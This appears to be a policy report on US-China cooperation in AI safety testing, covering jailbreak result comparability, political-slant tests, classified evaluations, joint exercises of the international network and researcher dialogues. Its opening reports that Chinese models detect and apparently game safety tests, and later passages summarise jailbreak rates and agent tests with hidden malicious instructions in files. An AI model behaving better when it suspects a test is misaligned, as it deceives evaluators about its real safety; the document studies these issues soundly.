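A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is, whichever country runs the test. Neo Research, a laboratory that studies model behaviour, found that Chinese models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is testing them (Constantin 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports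 that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

### Why the jailbreak figures don't match

Chinese and American testers both measure how much worse a model behaves when someone tries to trick it, but their results can't yet be compared directly, as the published figures show.

| Tester | Model | Attack | Published result | Point of comparison |
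|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT, 2025 | An unnamed Chinese reasoning model | "Inducement attacks" | Rate of harmful output rose by 200% | Apparently the same model without the attack |
| CAISI, September 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | A common jailbreak | Responded to 94% of malicious requests | American models, at 8% |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most malicious cyber requests | American models with their outer safeguards on |
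| Anthropic, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Simple techniques | Safeguards failed 64% to 100% of the time | Safeguarded Claude models, where the attacks never worked |

CAICT's figure can't be compared directly with CAISI's, because it gives the increase in the rate of harmful output under attack, while CAISI's gives the rate itself. A 200% rise means that the rate tripled. If the unnamed model normally produced harmful output 2% of the time, the attack raised that to 6%, which would be lower than the American models' rates in CAISI's 2025 test. If the normal rate was 30%, the attack raised it to 90%, close to DeepSeek's result. The normal rate can't have been above a third, since triple that would exceed 100%, but the rate under attack could still be almost anything. CAICT could resolve this by publishing the model's rate either with or without the attack.

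Even with that number, the testers would have to agree on what counts as harmful. American testers chose openly malicious requests. Chinese content tests also count obscenity and political material, on which a model might be much easier or harder to trick than on cyberattacks. Because the average depends on the mix of questions, two honest testers could get very different rates from the same model and the same jailbreak.

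The choice of safeguards matters as much. In its 2026 security and safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models as the public gets them, including any classifiers the developer had set up. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without added safeguards. This comparison is realistic for an American business deciding whether to buy access to a closed model or download an open one. But because it compares a complete product with a bare model, it can't show which developer did better at training its model to refuse. CAISI notes that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

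The choice of reference model can reverse a finding. In 2025 CAISI reported that an American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. In its 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used GPT-5.4 mini instead, and the Chinese model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI had a clear rule for choosing the reference, which excluded American models that were much weaker or charged much more per token. But prices and models had also changed on both sides between the two tests, and a finding about which country's AI costs less can be out of date by the next release.

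Smaller testing choices also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai supplies for such problems. On the same exploit benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3 a few days later. Since two reports from the same testers differed by that much, small differences between a Chinese laboratory's score and an American one may not mean much.

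### Political answers in a safety report

In its first test of how far models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's account of events, CAISI asked them 190 open-ended political questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as the American models.

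When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. This suggests that Chinese users, whom Beijing's content rules are meant to cover, get a more tightly controlled model than foreigners do. CAISI had enlarged its question set since the DeepSeek report, so the scores in the two reports aren't directly comparable.

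There is a good case for measuring political slant in these models. A company that builds a news or education service on a model needs to know whether the model will mislead readers about Xinjiang or Taiwan, and without testing the readers may never find out. CAISI also has explicit instructions to look for foreign influence in rival countries' models. A tester who can detect political slant in one language but not another has learned something about where hidden behaviour can be.

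The case against putting censorship findings in the same report as hacking and biology is that the two countries' testers can want opposite things from the same model. A DeepSeek model that follows the Party line is behaving as its regulator intends. CAISI criticised DeepSeek's models, including R1, for censorship, while CAICT and Ant Group treated R1's unfiltered reasoning on sensitive subjects as a risk. A developer can't fully satisfy both sides on these subjects, but it could on nerve agents.

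Political scores are useful to customers, but they belong in a separate report from tests of dangerous capabilities. Combining them gives Chinese institutions an easy reason to dismiss the whole report as propaganda, including the parts on hijacking and exploits that their own security teams could use. Chinese testers should separate them too, because foreigners can learn little from a single pass mark that covers both socialist values and chemical hazards.

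### Classified tests and a pause in publication

In 2026 the American government moved some of its testing out of public view. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that directs agencies to develop cybersecurity standards and ways to evaluate advanced AI, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). National-security agencies are to work with CAISI to build a classified benchmark of cyber abilities. A model that scores high enough on it becomes a "covered frontier model".

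A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, under terms that protect its secrets. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) stresses that the arrangement is voluntary. Classified testing began before the order. Asia Society reports that since April 2024 the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested, in a Top Secret setting, whether Anthropic's models could help someone acquire nuclear or radiological weapons.

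The obvious reason for secrecy is that attackers could learn what to aim for from a public list of the abilities that worry the government. But secrecy also makes shared standards harder to establish. American agencies could run the classified benchmark on a downloaded Chinese model without telling anyone, and the developer wouldn't learn that its model had exceeded the threshold or what the threshold was. CAICT couldn't repeat the test or adopt the threshold.

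A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight within the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. The story relied on unnamed sources, but it worried at least one Republican senator. In a letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) praised the centre for showing the public how Chinese models compare with American ones and for publishing research on their security flaws.

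If there was a full pause, it was short for Chinese models. CAISI (2026) published its summary on GLM-5.2 on 17 July. The Kimi K3 results followed six days later, and the GLM-5.3 assessment came out in September. NIST's list of releases shows no comparable report devoted to an American model in those months. By late 2026 the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and a remit that includes leading unclassified evaluations and assessing rival countries' systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*.

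The public learns about the weaknesses of Chinese models in detail, while the most sensitive tests of American models stay secret. The reports on Chinese models use American models as the standard of comparison. Even if every number is correct, Chinese readers could reasonably conclude that the US government publishes these results to compete.

### Who can inspect whose models

American testers can download most Chinese models, but Chinese testers can download only a few American ones, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is less capable than the company's best models. To test closed models, Chinese testers depend on whatever access the developer sells or allows.

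Even paying customers can lose access to a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut both off for every customer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order also covered citizens of allied countries, so it wasn't aimed at Chinese testers in particular. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the order might encourage people to adopt open models, including Chinese ones, because no government can cut off a copy already on someone's computer.

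In the case MacCarthy and Schonander describe, the Chinese think tank had asked for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and was refused. Anthropic had restricted that model to selected defenders after finding that it could build sophisticated exploits by itself.

Chinese institutions had a defensive reason to want the model. The selected defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, and a Chinese bank or power company may well run some of the same programs. Organisations with earlier access can repair their systems sooner. Z.ai has publicly made a similar argument, though about its own product rather than the think tank's request. When it launched GLM-5.3, it said that advanced cyber-defence tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not controlled by a few companies through closed models.

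Sherwood News reports that Anthropic keeps its strongest models from China because it fears they could be used in cyberattacks and would speed up Chinese research in every field. Anthropic also thinks China could gain an advantage over democracies by adopting AI faster in its economy and security services, even without the best models. A well-intentioned think tank couldn't easily answer these concerns about the Chinese state, because Anthropic would have no way to check who else was using the think tank's access.

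Anthropic had a stronger case for refusing open-ended access to the model than for refusing every kind of test. The model can find flaws for attackers as well as defenders, so open-ended access would have provided a tool for attacks. But checking a safeguard doesn't require that access. Anthropic could have run questions chosen by Chinese researchers and returned the scores, as long as the questions weren't a way of extracting exploits. That would have given Chinese institutions some evidence about the model's safeguards, but none of the help with repairs that a defender would want most.

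The asymmetry would shrink if Beijing limited the export of model weights, since American testers would then have no more right of access to Chinese models than the think tank had to Mythos.

### How far separate testing can go

For open-weight models, uncoordinated tests already achieve much of what a joint programme would. CAISI could check DeepSeek's claims against private benchmarks without asking DeepSeek. Four groups with different methods and interests reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.3's cyber abilities, which is more convincing than a single joint report. Separate testers can also publish bad news without negotiating over the wording.

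The main weakness of these tests is their timing, since only nine of the 857 releases in the SemiAnalysis count had a published safety result when they reached the public. If a Chinese developer let outsiders test a model a few weeks before release, it could still retrain the model or hold it back.

A tester who has the weights but no help from the developer may also miss some faults. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The training data and the developer's internal tests could help explain an odd result, or show that a suspected backdoor was an accident. But a developer with something to hide might withhold them even from a partner, so cooperation would only reduce this problem.

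Making the results comparable is easier. CAICT and CAISI could each test the same two open models, such as one from Alibaba and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and publish each model's results by name, including the normal rate, the rate under attack and the kinds of question asked. Neither would have to reveal dangerous prompts or send anyone abroad. Matching rankings would give each side a reason to take the other's reports more seriously. If the rankings differed, the testers would know where to look for the cause.

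Without some contact of this kind, one side can easily use test results against the other. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a national-security assessment within 72 hours of a major model release, according to the Chinese journal *Wenhua Zongheng*, which translated the think tank's report in September 2026. The journal's editors told readers that such reports reflect confrontational thinking and serve to lobby for the suppression of China. A 72-hour deadline would leave testers little time to ask the developer about a surprising result, and they would have little reason to try if they expected no answer.

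## Joint tests and international meetings with Chinese participants

Governments outside China have set up regular joint testing, but only among themselves. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It has published three joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for later tests that found none.

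### What the network tested

The first exercise was practice in running the same test in three places. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and performance in fourteen languages. Their experts met weekly to coordinate. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes acknowledged that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal anything new about the model.

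The second exercise, published in 2025, tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The institutes translated about 700 English prompts into nine languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Singapore's institute ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its judgements.

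Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, within about 10% to 15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In Mandarin and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning, then provided part of the harmful instructions anyway. The figures come from a single run with few human graders, so they are more useful for finding such problems than for ranking languages. In a separate part of the exercise, members gave Mistral Large more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 longer hacking tasks, according to the network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

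In July 2025 the network moved on to testing agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two models, each given 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools for jobs such as reading files and sending money. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent but involved a file with hidden malicious instructions, or left room for a careless mistake, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password. One model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%, well below the scores in the earlier chat tests.

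The low scores partly reflect incompetence. A model could fail by refusing a harmless request or misusing a tool, and about 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed for such reasons. The automated judges were also unreliable, disagreeing with human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. In one task the agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as benign. The judges were usually more lenient than the human graders, but in Mandarin both were stricter. If a Chinese laboratory and a foreign one each relied on an automated judge, part of any difference between their results could come from the judges.

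No Chinese institute took part in any of the three exercises. The first two didn't include a Chinese model, and Seah and colleagues don't name the models in the third. Australia ran its own check of the Mandarin tests in the second exercise, and Canada wrote the analysis of the Cantonese results.

Membership doesn't guarantee much control either. Adan and colleagues coded what each institute did and found that the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran and scored them. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. The United States stayed out of the third, so the network has completed a joint test without the country that has the most frontier developers.

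### A new name and the same members

In December 2025 members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing, which it links to public trust and wider use of AI. Britain became the network's coordinator. The United States, the network's first chair, hosted the San Diego meeting through CAISI, but its support had become less certain. Singer and colleagues report that $3.8 million of the $11 million the United States had promised was to come through its foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration had largely dismantled.

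China remained outside the network after the name change. The network had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). By then the members had completed their first joint guidance for outside evaluators, which covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability and keeping records. Chinese testers had no part in agreeing the guidance, though they can read and follow it.

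Dropping "safety" from its name could make the network easier for China to join, since measurement is less political than safety in the broad Chinese sense of *anquan*. But the American agency CAISI says its work with the network aims partly to "counter authoritarian influence".

### Who signed what, from Bletchley to New Delhi

China has been more welcome at the international AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The British government invited China despite considerable criticism. China, the United States, the European Union, Britain and 25 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The British and American governments announced their safety institutes at the same meeting.

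At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders of a smaller group of countries met without China and agreed to link their safety institutes. The network grew out of that agreement. China joined the ministers' session the next day but didn't sign the ministers' statement. The Chinese developer MiniMax joined Zhipu and 01.AI in signing the company commitments around the time of the next summit, according to Singer and colleagues.

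At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the main statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the meeting that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In New Delhi in February 2026, both the United States and China endorsed the final declaration, which was voluntary and focused more on spreading the benefits of AI than on dangerous capabilities.

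China has therefore endorsed three of the four main government texts, including the Paris statement, which the United States refused to sign. This is some evidence against the idea that American chip controls, which were in place before the first summit, have driven China out of international discussion of AI risks. But none of these texts requires a government to give foreign testers access to a model, so China's signatures are weak evidence of whether it would allow such testing if asked.

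The summits produced one shared piece of technical work, the International AI Safety Report, which summarises research on the capabilities and risks of advanced models. Three senior Chinese scientists helped oversee the report, and a Concordia AI employee helped write it. It reviews existing tests and includes no new ones.

### How China got a counterpart institute

The Bletchley summit also gave Chinese experts a model. According to Singer and colleagues, some of them wanted a body that could talk to the new British and American institutes, and several panellists backed the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024. Some took the Communist Party's call for AI oversight in July 2024 as a sign that top leaders were interested. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai began competing for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute.

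CnAISDA opened in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit as a network of existing institutions, so the government didn't have to choose between them. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry that had done little on AI safety. Tsinghua is at the centre of the network and supplies its address and telephone number. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now works at Tsinghua, presented CnAISDA in Paris and said it had government support, but nobody has explained exactly what that support consists of.

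Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research teams or budget for CnAISDA in mid-2025. The British institute, by comparison, had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website appeared to be only in English. Its name also differs by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

Several motives explain this design. China usually prefers to deal with such subjects at the United Nations, and a representative body gives it a place in discussions held elsewhere. The body also gives concerned scientists more standing at home and imposes no new testing requirement on Chinese companies. Singer and colleagues think that the experts are genuinely concerned about catastrophic risk, but that the government backed them mainly to gain a role in international discussions.

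In Paris, CnAISDA presented a text proposing more than it could carry out with its own resources: early-warning thresholds for models that could pose catastrophic risks, an international group of experts to assess them, and help from leading countries for developing countries to build safety-testing platforms. Other countries could take up these proposals with CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory, which do have testers. BAAI also tests models, but it is on the US Entity List, which could make American participation difficult.

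### Direct contact through London and Singapore

The British and Chinese governments began a formal dialogue on AI in 2025, separate from the talks between Washington and Beijing. Singer and colleagues note that UK AISI had approached Chinese organisations before then. The two governments have published no joint test, and UK AISI examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 2026 with CAISI, its US counterpart. The dialogue has not given outsiders any new evidence about a Chinese model, but it may still help officials know whom to call if a dangerous model appears.

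Singapore has come closer to testing alongside a Chinese institution, having worked with BAAI on red-teaming, according to Singer and colleagues. This was probably part of the Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge, which Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), first held in November and December 2024. Participants from nine Asian countries tried to get models to produce harmful stereotypes in English and in their own languages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* explains that no single organisation can test models across all of Asia's languages and cultures.

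Stereotypes are a convenient subject for a first exercise because testers need local knowledge to recognise an insult, and a list of successful prompts wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Success therefore doesn't show that the participants could work together on cyberattacks or biology. The 2026 round was about applications that leak private data, which is closer to security. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, as well as observers from the international network. Singapore also leads much of the network's joint testing and hosted the scientists who wrote the Singapore Consensus, a set of shared research priorities. It is therefore well placed to offer Chinese testers and network members a common exercise without first settling questions of membership.

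### China's new organisation and the United Nations

China has meanwhile been creating its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and most members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Vietnam, Iran and three other countries followed at the end of the month, and WAICO had 38 founding members by November.

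WAICO was still being set up in late 2026. The standing committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November (Beijing Daily, 2026), and the foreign ministry announced that China was the first country to ratify it. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. A ministry spokesman told Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, that the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and on building developing countries' capacity.

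Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviews the agreement article by article. WAICO is to match countries that need AI with countries that supply it, encourage open-source development, coordinate technical standards and governance rules, and share good practice, all for civilian uses. One of its stated purposes is to address AI risks together, but its listed functions do not include testing models. Its council can create subsidiary bodies, so members could add a testing centre later without a new treaty.

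Magliveras expects WAICO to appeal mainly to Asian and African states and doubts that Western governments will join. That split could produce two sets of standards for safety evaluation. If WAICO's members adopted China's existing tests, which concentrate on content, while the network's members followed their own guidance, the same model could be rated well in one group and badly in the other. Kenya belongs to the network and signed the WAICO agreement, so at least one country will be able to compare the standards from inside both groups.

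The UN bodies could reach both China and the United States but have no laboratories. The General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess existing research and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for talks between governments. The Dialogue first met in July 2026. Magliveras points out that neither body can make binding rules. A scientific panel could still help by explaining why two countries' tests of the same model give different results, if both countries publish enough detail.

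| Venue | Chinese participation | Testing of models |
|---|---|---|
| International network | None | Three published joint exercises |
| Singapore's red-teaming work | BAAI has worked with Singapore | Yes, on harmful stereotypes and later data leaks |
| CnAISDA | Made up of Chinese institutions | None as a network, though several members test separately |
| AI summits | Government attends, companies sign pledges | None |
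| UK-China dialogue | Government | No published joint test |
| WAICO | Founder and host | Not a listed function |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Open to China as a UN member | None |

### Whether to let Chinese testers in

The network's own results are a good argument for admitting Chinese testers. Vij and colleagues conclude that literal translation isn't enough and that prompts need adapting to each culture. In the agent tests, automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that the network has no Indian member and that Kenya had little control over the scoring tools, though they don't claim that this caused the errors. Still, speakers of a language are the most likely to notice a bad judgement in it, and an institute in Beijing or Shanghai has far more Chinese speakers than one in Canberra.

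Joint work would also address the mismatch between CAICT's and CAISI's jailbreak figures, since network members have spent three exercises learning to agree on questions and measures. Sharing much of the work so far would have revealed little that was not already public, because the first two exercises used models that anyone can download and most of the second used public question sets.

Objections to joint tests are more serious for cybersecurity and weapons, where the tests are sensitive. Singer and colleagues write that American policymakers worry that technical cooperation could improve Chinese capabilities with military uses, and that legislation has been proposed to restrict joint AI research. In an essay that UK AISI summarises, the Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible about evaluations but would withhold sensitive cyber and weapons data and what testers learn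 about jailbreaks. If evaluators should keep such material out of public reports, they would have even more reason to keep it from a rival state's testers.

Admitting a Chinese member could also lead the United States to leave the network. It has already missed one exercise, and a Chinese seat might give sceptics in Congress a reason to end its participation. The other members would then lose regular contact with CAISI, which has voluntary testing agreements with American developers. It is also unclear which Chinese body would take the seat. CnAISDA is nominally China's AI safety institute but has no testers of its own, and CAICT is part of a ministry whose job includes promoting Chinese industry.

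The drawbacks of full membership seem to outweigh the benefits for now, but excluding Chinese testers entirely is hard to justify. The members could invite CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory to help with the Mandarin part of a multilingual exercise, using downloadable models and public questions, and keep cyber and weapons testing among themselves. The network already divides its exercises this way, with separate leaders for each part. A Chinese institute might dislike a role limited to translating and grading, so the offer should include running one of the models.

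Chinese testers could also begin testing without an invitation, because Singapore's institute put the questions and scoring measures from the second exercise into a public toolkit. CAICT could run the Mandarin questions on the same two models and publish its scores alongside the network's scores.

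## Dialogues and joint papers between researchers

Researchers can meet without waiting for governments to decide who may take part. Chinese and American experts have held unofficial (Track 2) talks on AI since 2019, and groups of scientists have since drafted warnings, definitions and research agendas together. These texts can record agreement on definitions, principles or research priorities, but a shared test is needed to show how a particular model behaves.

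### Red lines and warnings

The best-known scientists attend the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began in October 2023. Its four founders are Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, runs the series with local partners. Private foundations pay for most work of this kind, according to *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a China Focus essay by the international-relations graduate Yaqi Li.

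Participants at the March 2024 meeting in Beijing agreed on red lines for AI. Under one, as quoted by Silicon UK, no AI system should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Others cover seeking power, deceiving a system's creators and helping to develop weapons. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes the enforcement plan the scientists proposed in Venice later that year. Developers would have to show their own national authorities that their systems stayed within the red lines, and countries could make market access depend on meeting global standards. But testers can't apply a rule against deception until someone decides which behaviour counts and how much is too much.

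Deception by AI models was the main subject of the July 2025 dialogue in Shanghai. The signatories called for red lines and for research into systems that are safe by design, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Deception matters for evaluation because a model that misleads its developer can also mislead a foreign tester, and several Chinese models already recognise when they are being tested.

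The fifth session took place at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the session's full statement. The signatories predicted that groups with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release, and to write those thresholds into "a legal compact" instead of relying on voluntary promises.

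The scientists recommended that each leading AI country develop "domestic capacity" to test frontier models for cyber and biological dangers, but did not ask for joint testing. They also wanted countries to share signs of AI-enabled cyberattacks, though this sharing would begin only after someone had misused a model.

### Two glossaries of the same terms

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began their dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded it. The teams usually meet in third countries. The fourteenth round, in Munich in February 2026, drew more than 40 people, according to the center's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026).

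The American and Chinese teams noticed early on that they lacked common definitions, but decided against negotiating any because a definition acceptable to both might have been too vague to use. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that each side instead describes how its own government uses a term, so that readers can compare the two. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) covers mostly military language, such as "weapons systems" and "command and control". The American team added nine terms, including "catastrophic risk", in March 2025 and "loss of control" in January 2026.

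The two entries on loss of control show why this is useful. The American entry defines it as humans being unable to direct or oversee an AI system, for example because the system deceives them or copies itself. The Chinese entry, in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), also includes any system that fails to operate in line with human objectives, which, read literally, would cover an ordinary malfunction. Under a subheading on weapons knowledge, it gives the example of terrorists learning from a model how to make a nerve agent, which American testers would call misuse.

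Two institutes could therefore both report on "loss of control" after running quite different tests. One might check whether a model tries to avoid being shut down, and the other whether it answers questions about chemical weapons. A negotiator could use the glossaries to spot that difference before signing anything, though the glossaries can't remove it.

The American definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. An event qualifies only if it permanently harms at least 20% of a country's people or makes at least half of its infrastructure or habitable land unusable. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the population but left infrastructure and land usable would not qualify. Testers who used this definition as a threshold would miss many dangers that both governments want to prevent.

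In Dubai in November 2025, the teams worked through scenarios about non-state groups and about AI systems that behave inconsistently, according to Tsinghua CISS's report on the thirteenth round (2025). Such exercises can show how each side would interpret an incident, but they do not measure any model.

### Singapore's list of research problems

The Singapore Consensus deals more directly with evaluation. It came from a conference hosted by Singapore's government in April 2025, where researchers agreed on priorities for technical safety research. Li counts 88 signatories from 11 countries. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 100 participants from 11 countries and lists contributors, who took part as individuals, not for their employers.

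A planning committee of eight, two of them from Tsinghua, wrote a draft based on existing reviews and research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and the British institute. The participants commented on it in several rounds. Because the committee sought points of broad agreement, the text is a poor guide to where Chinese and Western researchers differ.

The most useful idea for cooperation in Song and colleagues' paper is that some safety knowledge gives little competitive advantage, so rivals lose little by sharing it. They put risk thresholds and some risk evaluations in this category. They compare such sharing to that between Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety.

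A second conference, in May 2026, produced an updated agenda with contributors from 13 countries. People from Chinese institutions held five of the 14 seats on its steering committee, and one of the three lead writers came from Concordia AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. It also calls for developers to check what an open-weight model could do if someone retrained it for harm before they release it. CAISI did not run such a test when it examined GLM-5.2, so Chinese and Western researchers have at least agreed on a gap in the existing tests.

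### From papers to tests

China Focus lists two reports that Concordia AI wrote with Western partners. The first, written with the Carnegie Endowment in August 2024, was about international scientific assessments of AI risk. The second, written in March 2025 with partners including Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, examined AI safety as a global public good. In March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at a workshop at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare the two countries' rules for frontier AI. Li describes no joint text from the workshop.

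| Case | Organiser or funder | Output | Kind of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, from 2023 | Safe AI Forum and local partners | Five statements | Words |
| Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, from 2019 | Berggruen Institute, Minderoo Foundation | Parallel glossaries | Words |
| Concordia AI's joint reports, 2024 and 2025 | Concordia AI, Carnegie, Oxford | Two reports | Words |
| Fudan workshop, March 2026 | Fudan University | A comparison of rules | Words, at most |
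| Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 | Singapore's government | Two research agendas | Research priorities |

None of these projects has published a shared test of a model. The closest example is Singapore's red-teaming work with BAAI, which a government regulator organised.

The lack of joint testing is more likely due to who attends the dialogues than to a lack of access to models. A university group in Beijing and another in Oxford could download the same open model and compare their scores. But the dialogues bring together senior scientists and security scholars, who are good at drafting statements, while joint testing would need engineers who run evaluations. Some American institutions may also fear that joint technical work would help Chinese developers improve their models.

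That may be starting to change, at least in what people propose. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they detect an evaluation. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports his view that the best near-term result may be something "short of cooperation". Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, also wants the two countries to support "joint discussions on AI evaluation and safety testing", though not yet tests themselves (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, 2026).

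### Whether the work grew as official contact shrank

The older dialogues continued after President Trump returned to office but did not speed up. Brookings and CISS held three rounds between February 2024 and January 2025, and another three between February 2025 and February 2026. IDAIS met twice in 2024 and once in 2025. These dates only partly support Li's claim that research cooperation intensified while policy cooperation collapsed.

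The growth came from newer meetings. Singapore's conference began in 2025 and drew more countries and more Chinese companies in 2026. Tsinghua's CISS says it also held four rounds of talks with European experts in 2024 and 2025, mainly on military uses of AI. The Brookings dialogue also shifted from definitions of weapons to loss of control, which is much closer to what safety evaluators test.

The US and Chinese governments held only one meeting of their AI dialogue, in May 2024, before their presidents agreed in May 2026 to restart it. Saying that official cooperation "collapsed" therefore overstates how much of it there was. The unofficial talks began years before the 2024 meeting, so they can't simply have been a replacement for the official dialogue.

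### Whether governments listen

The strongest case that these dialogues influenced governments concerns nuclear weapons. By April 2024, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed that humans, not AI, must make the final decision to use them. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed human control over nuclear weapons that November. The teams had worked discreetly, partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to talk directly, so they plausibly contributed to the endorsement. But the order of events alone can't show that either president's advisers took the idea from them.

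Chinese leaders' language about loss of control is even harder to credit to the scientists. Xi Jinping used the phrase in July 2026, after five IDAIS sessions. But in July 2023, three months before IDAIS first met, China's UN ambassador told the Security Council that the world must prevent "risks beyond human control" (quoted by MIRI).

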